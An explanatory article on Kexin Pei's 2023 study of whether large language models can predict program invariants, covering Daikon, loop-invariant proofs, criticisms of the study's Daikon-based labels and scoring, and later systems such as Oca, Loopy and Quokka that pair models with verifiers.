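# Kexin Pei's 2023 study of whether large language models can reason about program invariants

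## Program invariants and how they were found before 2023

A program invariant is a property of a program's variables that holds every time execution reaches a given point. For example, at a line that reads from an array, an invariant might be "the index is smaller than the length of the array". In 2023 Kexin Pei and four colleagues tested whether a large language model could predict invariants from source code alone. Until then programmers had worked them out by hand or used static analysis, which reads the code without running it, or dynamic analysis, which draws conclusions from running it.

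Invariants matter most for proving programs correct. The standard way to show that a program meets its complete specification requires an invariant for every loop, as Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012) explain in *Loop invariants*. They also report the stronger view that nobody can understand a loop without knowing its invariant, even if most programmers know it only intuitively. A more everyday use of invariants is finding bugs. An edit in one file can break an assumption that code in another file depends on. If someone has written that assumption down as a check, the program fails at once instead of continuing with an unnoticed error.

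### Loop invariants and Hoare's rule

A loop can run any number of times, so a proof cannot follow each pass separately. It relies instead on a loop invariant, a property that holds before the loop starts and after each pass through it. Take a function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, for any n ≥ 0:

```
i = 0
s = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    s = s + i
return s
```

The function should return n(n+1)/2. To prove this for every n at once, one can use a rule that goes back to Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. Si, Dai and colleagues, in *Learning Loop Invariants for Program Verification* (2018), write it as three conditions, which a candidate invariant has to meet. Here is the check for "0 ≤ i ≤ n and 2s = i(i+1)":

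1. **The start.** The candidate must hold just before the first pass. At that moment i and s are both 0. Since n is not negative, 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n, and 2·0 = 0·1.
2. **One arbitrary pass.** If the candidate holds and i < n, the candidate must hold again after the pass. The new i is i+1, which is at most n because i was below n. The new s is s+i+1, and twice that is i(i+1) + 2(i+1) = (i+1)(i+2). This is the original formula with the new i in it.
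3. **The exit.** If the candidate holds and i < n is false, the desired result must follow. The only value left for i is n, so 2s = n(n+1).

The argument works like mathematical induction and does not depend on the number of passes. It assumes that the loop ends, which Hoare's rule leaves to a separate proof. This loop ends because n − i shrinks by one on each pass and cannot fall below zero. The argument also assumes that the numbers never grow too large for the computer to store.

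A loop invariant is inductive if the first two conditions suffice to prove it, and strong enough if the property to be proved follows from it at the exit. A true property may lack either quality. For example, "s ≥ 0" is true throughout the summation but is not inductive alone. If n = 3, i = −5 and s = 0, one pass gives i = −4 and s = −4. The program never reaches a state with i = −5, but "s ≥ 0" allows it, and the second condition covers every state that the candidate allows. Adding "i ≥ 0" repairs the proof. "0 ≤ i ≤ n" is inductive but not strong enough, because at the exit it yields only i = n and does not constrain s. "2s = i(i+1)" is also too weak on its own, because it does not rule out i > n at the exit.

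To find a candidate invariant, Furia and colleagues recommend starting from the desired result and loosening it. For example, replacing n with i in 2s = n(n+1) gives 2s = i(i+1), and the loop then increases i until it reaches n. This works for many textbook loops, but the general problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve it for every program.

### Daikon: invariants from observed runs

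Daikon, a tool that Michael Ernst and colleagues have developed since the late 1990s, avoids the proof problem by running the program and looking for patterns in the values. It reports likely invariants, which are properties that held in every observed run but may fail in others. In *Dynamically discovering likely program invariants to support program evolution* (2001), Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues applied Daikon to small programs from a textbook on program derivation, and it rediscovered the invariants defined there.

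*The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes how Daikon infers invariants from test runs. An add-on first inserts instructions into the program that record the variables' values at chosen points, mainly the entry and exit of each method (a function that belongs to a class). The user then runs the program on its tests, and each run produces a trace of these values. Daikon generates candidate invariants by filling in a fixed list of 75 templates with the variables available at each point. The templates include "x equals a constant", "x lies between a and b", "y = ax + b", "x ≤ y" and "x is sorted". In the basic version of the algorithm, Daikon initially treats every candidate as true, then goes through the recorded values one sample at a time and permanently removes any candidate that a sample contradicts.

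Daikon then filters the surviving properties. It estimates the probability that each property would appear by chance in random data, and drops the property if that probability is too high. It also drops any property implied by others on the list. It reports the rest as preconditions at a method's entry and postconditions at its exit.

According to its manual (2025), Daikon does not report loop invariants by default, because its add-ons record no values at the top of a loop. A user who wants them can insert a call to an empty method there and pass it the variables of interest. Daikon would then list properties that held on every observed iteration, but it does not test whether any of them is inductive or strong enough for a proof.

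The summation function shows how the method errs. Suppose the tests call it with n = 3, 5 and 10, so that it returns 6, 15 and 55. The candidates "n ≥ 3" at entry and "return > n" at exit hold for every sample, so both survive. Both fail at n = 1, where the function returns 1, so adding that test would remove them. (This example was worked by hand, not taken from Daikon's output; with only three samples, Daikon's filter for chance might well suppress both.) Daikon can also miss true properties, and more tests would not fix this. It can report "return = n(n+1)/2" only if some template has that form, and the examples that Ernst and colleagues list include none like it. The University of Washington warns its programming students that Daikon's output may contain properties that are not in the true specification and may omit properties that are.

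Ernst and colleagues describe a case from StackAr, a small textbook class that implements a stack (a list in which the last item added is the first removed). Daikon reported that no element on the stack was ever null, Java's marker for "no object". Nothing in the class requires this, but the tests had never pushed a null. Ernst and colleagues regard such a report as useful because it points to a gap in the tests. That helps someone improving a test suite, but the report is still wrong as a statement about the program.

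### Proving what Daikon guessed

A verifier can check Daikon's proposed invariants by trying to prove that each one holds in every possible run of the program. Nimmer and Ernst (2001), in *Static verification of dynamically detected program invariants*, did this with ESC/Java, a checker that looks for errors such as array indices out of bounds. On StackAr, Daikon proposed 88 invariants. ESC/Java's input language could not express 18 of them, and the checker proved the other 70. On DisjSets, a class that keeps track of non-overlapping sets of numbers, the language could express 82 of 144 proposed invariants, and ESC/Java proved 80 of those. The other two held in the tests only by coincidence, one of them because no test had put the second-to-last element into the same set as the last.

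Seven other programs were harder. With the tests that came with textbooks and course assignments, the output included many bounds that only happened to hold for the test inputs, such as "denom ≤ 19719720". Nimmer and Ernst found it tedious to extend the tests until these bounds disappeared.

ESC/Java is not sound, meaning that it can accept a false property as proved. As Nimmer and Ernst note in *Invariant Inference for Static Checking* (2002), it ignores arithmetic overflow and assumes that every loop runs either zero times or once. Under that assumption, the summation can return only 0 or 1, so ESC/Java would accept the false claim "return ≤ 1". This assumption about loops also spares users from writing loop invariants, so the high proof rates on StackAr and DisjSets concern properties of classes and methods. They don't show that Daikon can supply an inductive loop invariant.

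The same 2002 paper contains an experiment on whether imperfect suggestions help people. Forty-one experienced programmers, all new to ESC/Java, each received two of three small classes and up to an hour for each. They had to add annotations until the checker stopped issuing warnings. Some worked unaided. Others had Houdini, a static assistant that guesses many simple annotations and discards those that ESC/Java cannot prove (Nimmer and Ernst had to rebuild it from published descriptions). The rest received code that already contained Daikon's output from a tiny, a small or a good set of tests.

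Nobody finished the hardest class, a queue. On the other two, 36% of the unaided attempts succeeded, compared with 71% of those with either tool (p = 0.03). The experiment was too small to show a difference between Houdini and Daikon, although every user who had Daikon's output from good tests succeeded on these two classes. Over all three classes, the share of the necessary annotations that people wrote rose from 72% to 86%. Daikon's users also wrote more true properties than the task required, 1.75 times the minimum with good tests, compared with 1.25 times for people with Houdini or no tool. There was no measurable increase in the time taken.

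With the tiny test sets, between 35% and 63% of Daikon's suggestions were wrong, but its users still did better than people with no help. The wrong suggestions did little harm because ESC/Java flagged the annotations it could not prove, so users could delete them fairly easily.

### Learning to find and judge invariants

Daikon analyzes each program from scratch, without using what it found in earlier ones. Before large language models, researchers tried applying machine learning in two different ways, one aimed at loop invariants for proofs and the other at Daikon's output.

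Si and colleagues built Code2Inv (2018) for the first purpose. It turns a program into a graph whose edges record syntax, the order of execution and repeated uses of the same variable. A neural network reads the graph and assembles a candidate loop invariant one sub-expression at a time. Z3, an automated theorem prover, then checks the three conditions of Hoare's rule. If one fails, Z3 returns a counterexample, a set of concrete values that breaks the condition. The training reward depends on how far the candidate got through the checks and how many of the collected counterexamples it handles. Because Code2Inv learns from these rewards, it does not need a training set of correct invariants, few of which existed.

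In one of their examples, a program sets x to −50 and leaves y arbitrary. While x < 0, it adds y to x and then adds 1 to y. The invariant "x < 0 or y > 0" proves that y > 0 when the loop ends. Each pass preserves the invariant because it keeps x below zero if y is negative and makes y positive otherwise. Code2Inv found the invariant after 26 calls to Z3, while LoopInvGen, a leading search-based tool, crashed on the same program after 1,119 calls.

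Code2Inv solved 106 of 133 small programs, each with a single loop. The best competing solver, which learned decision trees over hand-designed features, solved 100, and LoopInvGen solved 77. The time limit was 12 hours per program. Code2Inv solved 92 within one hour, and Si and colleagues concede that it was not faster than the best existing solvers.

Ryan, Wong and colleagues (2019), in *CLN2INV*, trained a different kind of network on traces and solved all 124 problems in the Code2Inv benchmark that are solvable in theory. *Learning to Find Proofs and Theorems by Learning to Refine Search Strategies* (2022) then reported that a generic search strategy, which used no learning and fit on a page of pseudocode, solved every Code2Inv problem in a few seconds. A high score on these programs is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned to reason about loops.

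The other line of work still used trace-based detection to propose invariants, but trained a network to judge them. Hellendoorn, Polozov and colleagues (2019), in *Are My Invariants Valid?*, began by checking Daikon's output by hand on 35 methods from seven open-source C# projects. Of nearly 500 preconditions and postconditions, their raters judged about 32% valid, 43% invalid and 26% irrelevant to the method. These results are much worse than those on StackAr and DisjSets, but the methods came from large projects rather than self-contained textbook classes, and the standard was different, since a true property could still count as irrelevant.

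Hand-checking could not yield enough examples to train a network, so Hellendoorn and colleagues produced labels automatically. In each of a hundred runs, they executed a random tenth of each project's tests and inferred invariants with a simplified detector of their own, because Daikon was too slow. They labelled an invariant "valid" if it held in every run where its method appeared and "invalid" if any run contradicted it. In the summation example, a run with only n = 3 and n = 5 would produce the invariant "n ≥ 3", which another run with n = 1 would contradict. The procedure produced about 95,000 labelled invariants. The group acknowledged that the labels were noisy, as nearly 30% of the invariants that the raters had judged invalid were labelled "valid".

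The network read a method's source code as a graph, together with one proposed invariant, and estimated the probability that the invariant was valid. Its score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen valid invariant ranks above a randomly chosen invalid one; guessing gives 50%. On the hand-made labels, the network scored 83%, while a version that saw only the invariant scored 61%. On the automatic labels, the two versions scored roughly 76% and 75%, which on its own would suggest that reading the code hardly helps.

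These networks learned from small, specialised collections of programs. Large language models learn from much more data, in two stages described in *Towards General Loop Invariant Generation* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023). In pretraining, a model learns general patterns of language, and of code where the data include it, by predicting missing words in a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, it then trains on a smaller set of examples for one task, each paired with the desired answer. For invariants, these answers were scarce, and Pei's 2023 study took them from Daikon.

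## The 2023 study: predicting invariants without running the program

In 2022 Kexin Pei, then a doctoral student at Columbia University, was a research intern at Google DeepMind. According to Pei's website, the internship was with Charles Sutton, David Bieber, Kensen Shi, Pengcheng Yin and Henryk Michalewski. All but Michalewski became Pei's co-authors on *Can Large Language Models Reason about Program Invariants?* (2023), which appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. In *Quokka*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) call it the first work to evaluate large language models on generating invariants.

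The study tested whether a model could read a program's source code and predict the properties, called likely invariants, that Daikon would report after observing the program run. It did not test whether any prediction was inductive or strong enough for a proof.

### Learning from execution: Trex

Pei had already built several models that learned from program executions how to analyze code without running it. These models work on binary code, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. One of them, Trex (2022), detects whether two pieces of binary code do the same thing. This helps find known vulnerabilities in routers and similar devices, whose makers often reuse code from elsewhere.

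It can be hard to tell from their text that instructions behave similarly. Pei gives an example in the lecture slides *Analyzing and Securing Software via Robust and Generalizable Learning*. One pair of instructions sets a register (a small storage slot in the processor) to 0 and then adds 22. Another pair clears the register with a logical operation and then subtracts −22. Both pairs leave 22 in the register but share almost no text.

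Running the code would reveal the match, but Pei puts the cost at about one second per function, or more than 11 days for a million functions. A run also covers only some of the paths through the code. Experienced programmers often manage without running anything, because they have seen what similar code did before. Pei calls this "mental execution" and tried to give a model the same ability in three steps:

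1. **Collect traces.** A tool executes small pieces of many programs in isolation. It records the values that each instruction used and whether the instruction ran at all.
2. **Pretrain on code and traces together.** The training procedure hides parts of both, and the model learns to fill them in. Suppose a register holds 2, one instruction subtracts 1 and the next adds 3, which leaves 4. If the result of the subtraction is missing, the model has to calculate 2 − 1. If the starting value is missing, it has to work backwards from "? − 1 = 1". If the word "add" is missing, it has to find the operation that turns 1 and 3 into 4. The procedure hides more as training goes on, so the model has to combine the effects of several instructions.
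3. **Fine-tune on code alone.** For the final task, such as comparing two functions, dummy values take the place of the trace. From then on the model needs no execution.

With Trex, a search through 1.4 million functions took 6.3 seconds. Pei looked for 16 known vulnerabilities in the built-in software of four devices and found 15, 16, 7 and 14 of them.

The slides also show a weakness. When the task was to subtract 3 from a small number, the model gave the correct answer a probability of 98%. When Pei replaced the small number with a much larger one, the model's top two guesses were both wrong, and it gave the first a probability of only 28%. Pei wrote on the slide, "Does not extrapolate well". The model had apparently learned the results of subtraction for familiar values rather than a general rule.

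That test concerned the binary-code models, and the slides include no such test for invariants. In a 2023 poster, Pei nevertheless places the invariant study in the same line of research, under "execution-aware program representation". Invariants suit this approach because each one summarizes what happens over many runs. But the study used execution differently from Trex, whose pretraining data included recorded values. According to the study's abstract, the invariant model was trained on source code and then fine-tuned to generate invariants, so what it learned about particular runs came from Daikon's summaries of them.

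### Training on Daikon's output

Pei and colleagues ran Daikon on Java programs to get the answers for fine-tuning. In *LEMUR*, Wu, Barrett and Narodytska (2023) call these programs synthetic, which would mean they were made for the purpose, not taken from working software. The study's abstract does not describe the programs, so *LEMUR* is the only source for that label.

A training example might pair the source code of the summation function from the previous section with the invariants Daikon reports after a varied set of runs, perhaps "n ≥ 0" at the entry and "return ≥ n" at the exit. After training on many such examples, the model receives the code of a new program, without test inputs or traces, and writes the invariants.

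Some of these answers are hard to get from the code. The summation function never checks that n is non-negative and would run without error on −5, but Daikon reports "n ≥ 0" because no test used a negative number. A model that sees only this function has to guess that invariant from the way people usually call such functions. Predicting Daikon's output therefore requires both working out what the code does and guessing which inputs it will receive.

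Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026) point out in *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* that a model trained to imitate Daikon is limited to Daikon's templates. For the summation, this probably rules out "return = n(n+1)/2", the most informative fact about the function.

### Predicting invariants with a scratchpad

Pei and colleagues got their best results with a scratchpad, intermediate text that a model writes before its answer and can use in later steps. Bieber, Sutton and Michalewski had helped develop the technique in *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021), a study of predicting what a program will output. It used small artificial Python programs with simple loops and if-statements. The model either had to give the final result immediately or first wrote out the program's execution step by step. For the summation with n = 3, the written steps would be i = 1 and s =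 1 after the first pass, then i = 2 and s = 3, then i = 3 and s = 6.

Writing out the steps in a scratchpad led to more correct results on the 200 test programs, both for models given only a few examples in their prompt and for models fine-tuned on 400 training programs. Fine-tuning also helped more with the scratchpad than without it.

The invariant study adapted this idea by filling the scratchpad with properties that should hold in every run, instead of the values from a single run. The model starts at the beginning of the program and predicts the invariants at one point after another. Its input at each later point includes its earlier predictions.

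For the summation function, direct prediction would mean reading the code and immediately writing "return ≥ n" for the exit. With a scratchpad, the model could write:

1. **At the entry:** n ≥ 0
2. **Just before the loop:** i = 0 and s = 0
3. **Just after the loop:** i = n and s ≥ n
4. **At the exit:** return ≥ n

The property "i = n" in the third line depends on "n ≥ 0" in the first. If n were −2, the loop would never run and i would still be 0. A model with a scratchpad has already written "n ≥ 0" and can use it, while a model predicting directly has to account for it without writing it down.

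Early mistakes can also lead to later ones. If the model wrote "n ≥ 1" at the entry, "return ≥ 1" would seem to follow at the exit, but the function returns 0 when n is 0.

This example was worked by hand, and the study may have used different points. The only detail about them in the abstract is that the model predicts invariants "sequentially through a program". The abstract doesn't specify whether any points were inside loops, where Daikon records nothing by default. It also omits the model's size, the number of programs and the margin by which the scratchpad beat direct prediction.

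### What "five traces" means

As their main result, Pei and colleagues report that the model's invariants were about as good as those a dynamic analysis tool finds from traces of five program runs.

According to Arvan and colleagues, the study compared the model's predictions for each program with the list of invariants that Daikon reported after 200 runs. The model reached 86% precision (the share of its predictions that were on Daikon's list) and 86% recall (the share of Daikon's list that it predicted). If Daikon listed 50 invariants and the model also predicted 50, these scores would mean that 43 were on both lists.

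Suppose the smallest n in five runs of the summation is 3. Daikon then keeps the false candidates "n ≥ 3" and "return > n". If the 200 runs include n = 0 and n = 1, Daikon rejects both candidates and reports the weaker "n ≥ 0" and "return ≥ n" instead. A model that predicted the weaker pair from the code would match the reference list, while Daikon with five runs would not.

Each further run can remove more false candidates, so Daikon gets closer to the reference list. With the same 200 runs, it would match the list exactly, because the list is its own output, so no model could beat it. But the study could measure how many runs Daikon needed to catch up with the model, which was about five. Arvan and colleagues describe this less favorably, saying that the model outperforms Daikon only when Daikon sees five runs or fewer.

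Later summaries sometimes omit this condition. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Generate Verifiable Specifications* (2024), for example, describes the predicted invariants as "on par with Daikon". That is too generous, because a reasonable test suite will often call a function far more than five times, and Daikon would then reproduce the reference list better than the model does. The 86% also measures agreement with Daikon, which can be wrong. Arvan and colleagues could not compare their tool with the model because the model is not public.

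A model that matches even five runs is useful when the program is difficult to run. Daikon needs a complete, compilable program and tests that exercise it. A model can work from a single unfinished function or from code that has no tests yet.

Running Daikon on large programs can also take a lot of time and disk space. Arvan and colleagues used it on 11 open-source Java projects, which took 2,817 minutes (about 47 hours) and 827 GB of disk space. Those totals include only a sample of the values from three projects, because their full traces were too much for Daikon or the computing cluster. For one of the three, the networking library Netty, recording the full trace took almost 60 hours and filled 2.3 TB. Daikon then ran on the trace for another ten and a half hours before failing.

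The 2023 approach still requires running Daikon on the training programs, but only once, before the model is used. The trained model then predicts a new program's invariants from its source code, without having to run the program as Daikon does.

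## Objections to the study's labels and scoring

Pei and colleagues used Daikon's output both as training labels and as the standard for scoring the model's predictions. Later papers criticize both uses.

### False labels

In *ClassInvGen*, Sun, Agashe and colleagues (2025) object to the training data, arguing that a model fine-tuned on Daikon's invariants inherits their tendency to fit the particular tests too closely. For the summation function, it might learn false bounds such as "n ≥ 3". Wei and colleagues say the scoring has the same problem, because a model scores higher if it repeats a false invariant from Daikon's list than if it leaves it out.

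How much Daikon's mistakes matter depends on what the model is for. If it is meant to replace Daikon on code that is hard to run, Daikon's output is the right answer by definition, mistakes included. The reference lists came from 200 runs per program, enough to remove many accidental bounds. Neither group of critics gives an error rate for the study's own labels. The 43% that Hellendoorn and colleagues found invalid came from large C# projects with ordinary test suites, so it may not apply to synthetic programs with many runs. But anyone who wants true statements about a program needs to know the error rate, which cannot be measured by agreement with Daikon.

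### Equivalent statements

Wei and colleagues also point out that comparison with Daikon can reject a correct answer because of how the model wrote it. For whole numbers, "a > 0" and "a ≥ 1" mean the same thing, but a direct comparison treats them as different.

Marking equivalent statements as different can only lower a model's score, so the 86% may understate how often the model and Daikon agreed in meaning. The effect is probably smaller for this model than for one that chooses its own wording, because Daikon writes each type of property in a fixed form and fine-tuning teaches the model that form. A solver such as Z3 can easily correct the mistake by checking whether each statement implies the other, but it needs the variable's type. If a could be a fraction, 0.5 would satisfy "a > 0" but not "a ≥ 1".

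### True but too weak

A third objection from Wei and colleagues is that the study checked only whether an invariant was correct, not whether it was strong enough for a proof. Any statement that is always true passes this check, even if it is too weak to be useful in the proof. In their example, the goal is to prove that x is not 700 at the end of a program. The invariant "x > 0" is true but allows x to be 700. The invariant "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" rules out 700, which is a multiple of 7.

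In the study's defense, an invariant is strong or weak only relative to a property one wants to prove, and Daikon's output doesn't include such a property. Pei and colleagues also list four uses for invariants, and a weak invariant can help with three of them: understanding programs, finding bugs and analyzing vulnerabilities. The objection still holds for the fourth, formal verification, and it applies equally to whether an invariant is inductive.

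### Can a model outperform the tool that trained it?

Liu and colleagues see a "fatal weakness" in using Daikon as the oracle, the source of correct answers. They argue that the trained model cannot outperform Daikon, so its only advantage is speed.

Once trained, however, the model does not need to run a program to predict its invariants, so even an imperfect prediction is an improvement for code that Daikon cannot run.

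A model can avoid repeating its teacher's mistakes, but only if those mistakes are scattered. Suppose the training data contain 100 functions much like the summation. Daikon correctly reports "n ≥ 0" for 80 of them, but gaps in the tests lead it to report various false bounds, such as "n ≥ 2" or "n ≥ 7", for the other 20. If nothing in the code indicates which function has which false bound, the model's best guess is "n ≥ 0" every time. It would then be right about all 100 functions, compared with Daikon's 80. But if testers usually forget to try n = 0, Daikon will usually report "n ≥ 1", and the model will learn that instead.

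Hellendoorn and colleagues give an example of a network that partly overcame bad labels. A method in the logging library Log4Net begins by checking whether the variable m_stream is null, which implies that it can be, so the proposed precondition "m_stream is not null" is false. A version of the network given only the invariant ranked it in the top 20% for validity, since most such statements are true. The version also given the code ranked it in the bottom half, below almost all the valid invariants, although its training data contained many misleading examples. However, that network had also trained on invariants labelled "invalid", whereas a model that learns to write out Daikon's lists trains only on invariants Daikon accepted.

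The study's scoring could not have shown that Pei's model improved on Daikon, even if it did. In the example with 100 functions, the scoring would count the model's 20 corrections as errors.

### A worked example of the scoring

For the earlier tests of the summation function, with n = 3, 5 and 10, the table compares three possible labels with three predictions from an imaginary model.

| Statement | Label | Prediction | True for every n ≥ 0? |
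|---|---|---|---|
| n ≥ 3 | yes | no | no |
| return > n | yes | no | no, fails at n = 0 and n = 1 |
| return ≥ 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| return ≥ n | no | yes | yes |
| 2·return = n(n+1) | no | yes | yes |

Only "return ≥ 0" appears in both the list of three predictions and the list of three labels, so precision and recall are both 1/3. All three predictions are true, but two of the labels are false. A model that copied the labels would still score 100% on both measures.

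Scoring would be slightly better if it accepted any statement that follows logically from the labels. It would then accept "return ≥ n", which follows from "return > n", and precision would rise to 2/3. But it would still reject "2·return = n(n+1)", the most informative statement in the table, because that does not follow from the labels.

The example is deliberately harsh, because 200 varied runs would probably remove the two false labels. Daikon would also normally omit "return ≥ 0" because the other two labels imply it.

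### Oca: a model proposes and tests filter

Finding out whether a language model can produce better invariants than Daikon requires judging both against a standard other than Daikon. Arvan and colleagues, including Daikon's developer Ernst, made such a comparison in October 2026 with a tool called Oca.

Oca prompts an existing model, GPT-4.1 mini, instead of training one on Daikon's output. It gives the model the code of a method and information about its class, and requests up to five invariants for each entry and exit. The model can write any true-or-false expression in Java, including one that calls the program's own methods. Oca discards expressions that are malformed or trivially true, inserts the rest into the program as checks, and runs the existing tests. It reports an invariant if the tests evaluated it at least once and it was never false.

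Because these checks are code, they can interfere with the program. If a test fails only after Oca inserts the checks, Oca searches for the ones responsible and disables them. It also stops runs that appear to hang and disables the check that was running.

This freedom lets Oca report properties that Daikon cannot express. For example, one method in Spring, a Java framework, converts a collection to another type, but returns it unchanged if it already has a suitable type. Oca reported this rule, while Daikon reported only that the method did not modify one of the object's fields. Across 11 projects, an average of 28% of Oca's invariants called a project-specific method and 5% related more than three variables, neither of which Daikon's templates allow.

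To compare accuracy, Arvan and colleagues took 50 invariants from each tool, covering 19 methods in six projects. One of them rewrote Daikon's invariants as Java expressions to hide which tool had produced them. Two others judged whether each invariant followed from the program and its evident purpose, and a third author settled the 11 disagreements. They found 9 false positives among Oca's 50 invariants (18%) and 38 among Daikon's 50 (76%). If each tool's 50 invariants were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 10–31% and 63–86%. The true uncertainty is larger because many invariants came from the same methods, but the gap between the tools is wide.

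The evidence on finding bugs is weaker. Arvan and colleagues used 25 real bugs, the latest five from each of five Java projects. They inferred invariants from the faulty program, leaving out the tests that reveal the bug. They counted a tool as exposing the bug if one of the omitted tests then broke an invariant that held throughout the tests of the corrected program. Oca exposed 9 bugs and Daikon exposed 4. Five of Oca's 9 came from one project, Collections, where Daikon exposed one. On the other four projects, Oca exposed 4 and Daikon exposed 3.

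*SEMLOC* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with Daikon on locating faults in Python functions. The models' proposed properties ranked the faulty line first in 32.2% of programs, against 3.8% for Daikon's invariants. The models had an advantage because they were also given the failing tests, while Daikon used only the passing ones. Only 58.9% of the models' properties held on the corrected programs.

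Oca avoids imitating Daikon's templates and mistakes, but it has to run the program, and the main attraction of the 2023 approach is that it doesn't. Oca's results are also still only likely invariants.

### Does predicting invariants show reasoning?

The word "reason" in the title of Pei and colleagues' study can mean several things. In a weak sense, a model reasons about invariants if it predicts them correctly for programs it has not seen. A stricter sense requires its answer to depend on what the program does, so that renaming a variable makes no difference. An even stricter sense might require the model to derive the invariant through valid steps.

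The 86% result supports the claim only in its weak sense, and some researchers doubt even that. In *Can LLMs Formally Reason as Abstract Interpreters for Program Analysis?*, Mitchell, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that the model may have been matching patterns, because the training and test data were similar. Experiments on other models give some idea of what the stricter tests would involve.

#### FormalBench: the same program written differently

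Le-Cong, Le and Murray (*Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, 2025) regard likely invariants as too narrow a test because they describe only part of a program's behavior. Their benchmark, FormalBench, requires a model to write a full specification, including any loop invariants, for each of 700 Java programs. A verifier then tries to prove that the program meets the specification.

Since a model could pass by writing a trivial specification, FormalBench also measures completeness. It introduces small faults into each program and counts how many of the faulty versions violate the specification. For example, changing "i < n" to "i <= n" in the summation would make the loop add one number too many. The faulty program would still satisfy "return ≥ n", but it would violate "2·return = n(n+1)".

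Without worked examples in the prompt, the best model, GPT-4o, produced a provable specification for 11.2% of the programs. DeepSeek-V3 achieved the best result with examples and step-by-step instructions, 16.6%. On programs with loops, the success rate stayed below 10%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures don't show what current models can do.

Le-Cong and colleagues then tested three models on 1,794 altered programs that behaved exactly like the originals. Typical changes were renaming variables or turning a switch statement into if-statements. When the models had succeeded on the original program, DeepSeek-V3 failed on 27.2% of the altered versions, GPT-4o on 29.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 39.2%. Le-Cong and colleagues conclude that the models depend more on how code is written than on what it does.

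That conclusion is plausible, but these percentages probably exaggerate the effect. Overall success fell much less, for example from 11.9% to 10.9% for GPT-4o, which suggests that the models also succeeded on some altered programs after failing on the originals. The experiment used a setting that makes a model's answers vary between attempts, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

Many of the failures also had causes other than misunderstanding the program. The most common was a syntax error in JML, the specification language. Models also often used operators that the verifier could not reason about, such as the one for sums. A specification that gave the summation's result as "the sum of all k from 1 to n" would be correct, but the verifier could not prove it. Nearly 30% of failures involved postconditions, loop invariants or limits on the size of numbers. With Java's standard 32-bit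 integers, for instance, the summation overflows once n exceeds 65,535, so a provable specification has to exclude larger values. When the researchers explained the errors and let the models try again, success rose from about 16% to 20%.

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2026) describes a different test, in which the rules of the programming language can change. If "+" meant subtraction, for instance, a model would have to apply the stated rule instead of relying on the code in its training data.

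#### Abstract interpretation: checking the steps

Mitchell and colleagues examined whether models could derive invariants step by step. They used abstract interpretation, a form of static analysis that tracks the range of values each variable could have.

In the summation, i is 0 before the loop. After one pass it could be 0 or 1, so its range becomes [0, 1], and after another pass [0, 2]. Since n could be any size, the range would keep growing forever. An operation called widening prevents this by substituting infinity for any bound that keeps growing. The range becomes [0, ∞), and further passes do not change it. The resulting invariant, "i ≥ 0", is true and inductive, but it is too weak to prove the formula for the sum, because ranges for single variables cannot express a relationship such as 2s = i(i+1).

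The experiment tested four models on 22 small C programs from a verification competition, rewritten in a simpler language. The prompts demonstrated two methods. In one, the model went through the program statement by statement. In the other, it wrote an equation for the ranges of values at each point in the program, then solved the equations by repeated updates. A verifier checked whether the final ranges included every value that could occur.

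Working statement by statement, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave correct ranges at every point in 20 of the 22 programs, while Llama 3.1 did so in at most seven. With the other method, the models nearly always wrote the right equations but often failed to solve them. They commonly kept updating ranges that had already settled and never reached a final answer.

Mitchell and colleagues describe three kinds of error in the written steps:

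- **Forgotten or misapplied operations.** Some models forgot to widen. In another case, Gemini had the range [0, 0] for i and applied the condition i ≤ 9. The range should have stayed the same, but Gemini changed it to [0, 9]. That range still includes the true value, so a check of the answer alone would miss the mistake.
- **Steps in the wrong order.** In a program with six nested loops, DeepSeek-R1 applied some operations before reaching the statements they belonged to.
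- **Short-circuiting.** Models sometimes gave final ranges that their written steps could not have produced.

DeepSeek-R1 also sometimes wrote incorrect equations but ended with correct ranges, so a model's written steps do not always show how it reached its answer. In the 2023 study, writing invariants in order on a scratchpad improved the model's predictions, but that does not establish that the model derived each invariant from the ones before it.

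## From predicted invariants to checked proofs, 2023 to 2026

Later in 2023, researchers began to pair language models with verifiers. The model proposes an invariant and the verifier tries to prove it. A wrong proposal wastes time, but it cannot lead to a false proof if the verifier is sound. This design also needs no reference invariants from Daikon, because the verifier checks the meaning of each proposal instead of comparing its wording with a list.

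### Loopy: pooling the guesses

*Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues, 2023) presents Loopy, an early system of this kind. Loopy prompts GPT-4 up to 15 times for the loop invariants of a C program. The Frama-C checker then tests each set of answers against the conditions of Hoare's rule. If no set passes, Loopy pools all the answers and repeatedly removes those that fail, as Houdini did with its own guesses two decades earlier.

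Suppose the pool for the summation function contains "s > i", "i ≥ 0", "s ≥ 0", "i ≤ n" and "2s = i(i+1)". Loopy removes "s > i" because it is false at the start, when both variables are 0. The other four together prove the result. The candidate "s ≥ 0" is not inductive alone, but the check on each candidate may assume the others, and "s ≥ 0" is inductive given "i ≥ 0". Even without pooling, GPT-4 solved 293 of 469 small single-loop programs.

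### Quokka: two queries to a verifier

Wei and colleagues suspected that newer models no longer needed this kind of rescue. Their system, Quokka, asks a model for a single invariant at the start of one loop. It then puts two questions to UAutomizer, a leading verifier for C programs, and runs them in parallel:

1. Does the candidate hold every time execution reaches that point?
2. Does the goal hold if UAutomizer assumes the candidate, and so ignores any run in which the candidate fails?

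If both queries succeed, the goal is proved. The second query covers only the runs in which the candidate holds, but the first shows that it holds in every run. Suppose someone wants to prove the false claim that the summation never returns more than 10, and the model proposes "s ≤ 10". The second query succeeds because the claim follows from the candidate, but the first fails because n = 5 gives 15.

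If the second query finds a run that violates the goal, the goal is false even if the candidate is also false. An assumption can only remove runs, so the violation also occurs in the original program. In all other cases, Quokka draws no conclusion.

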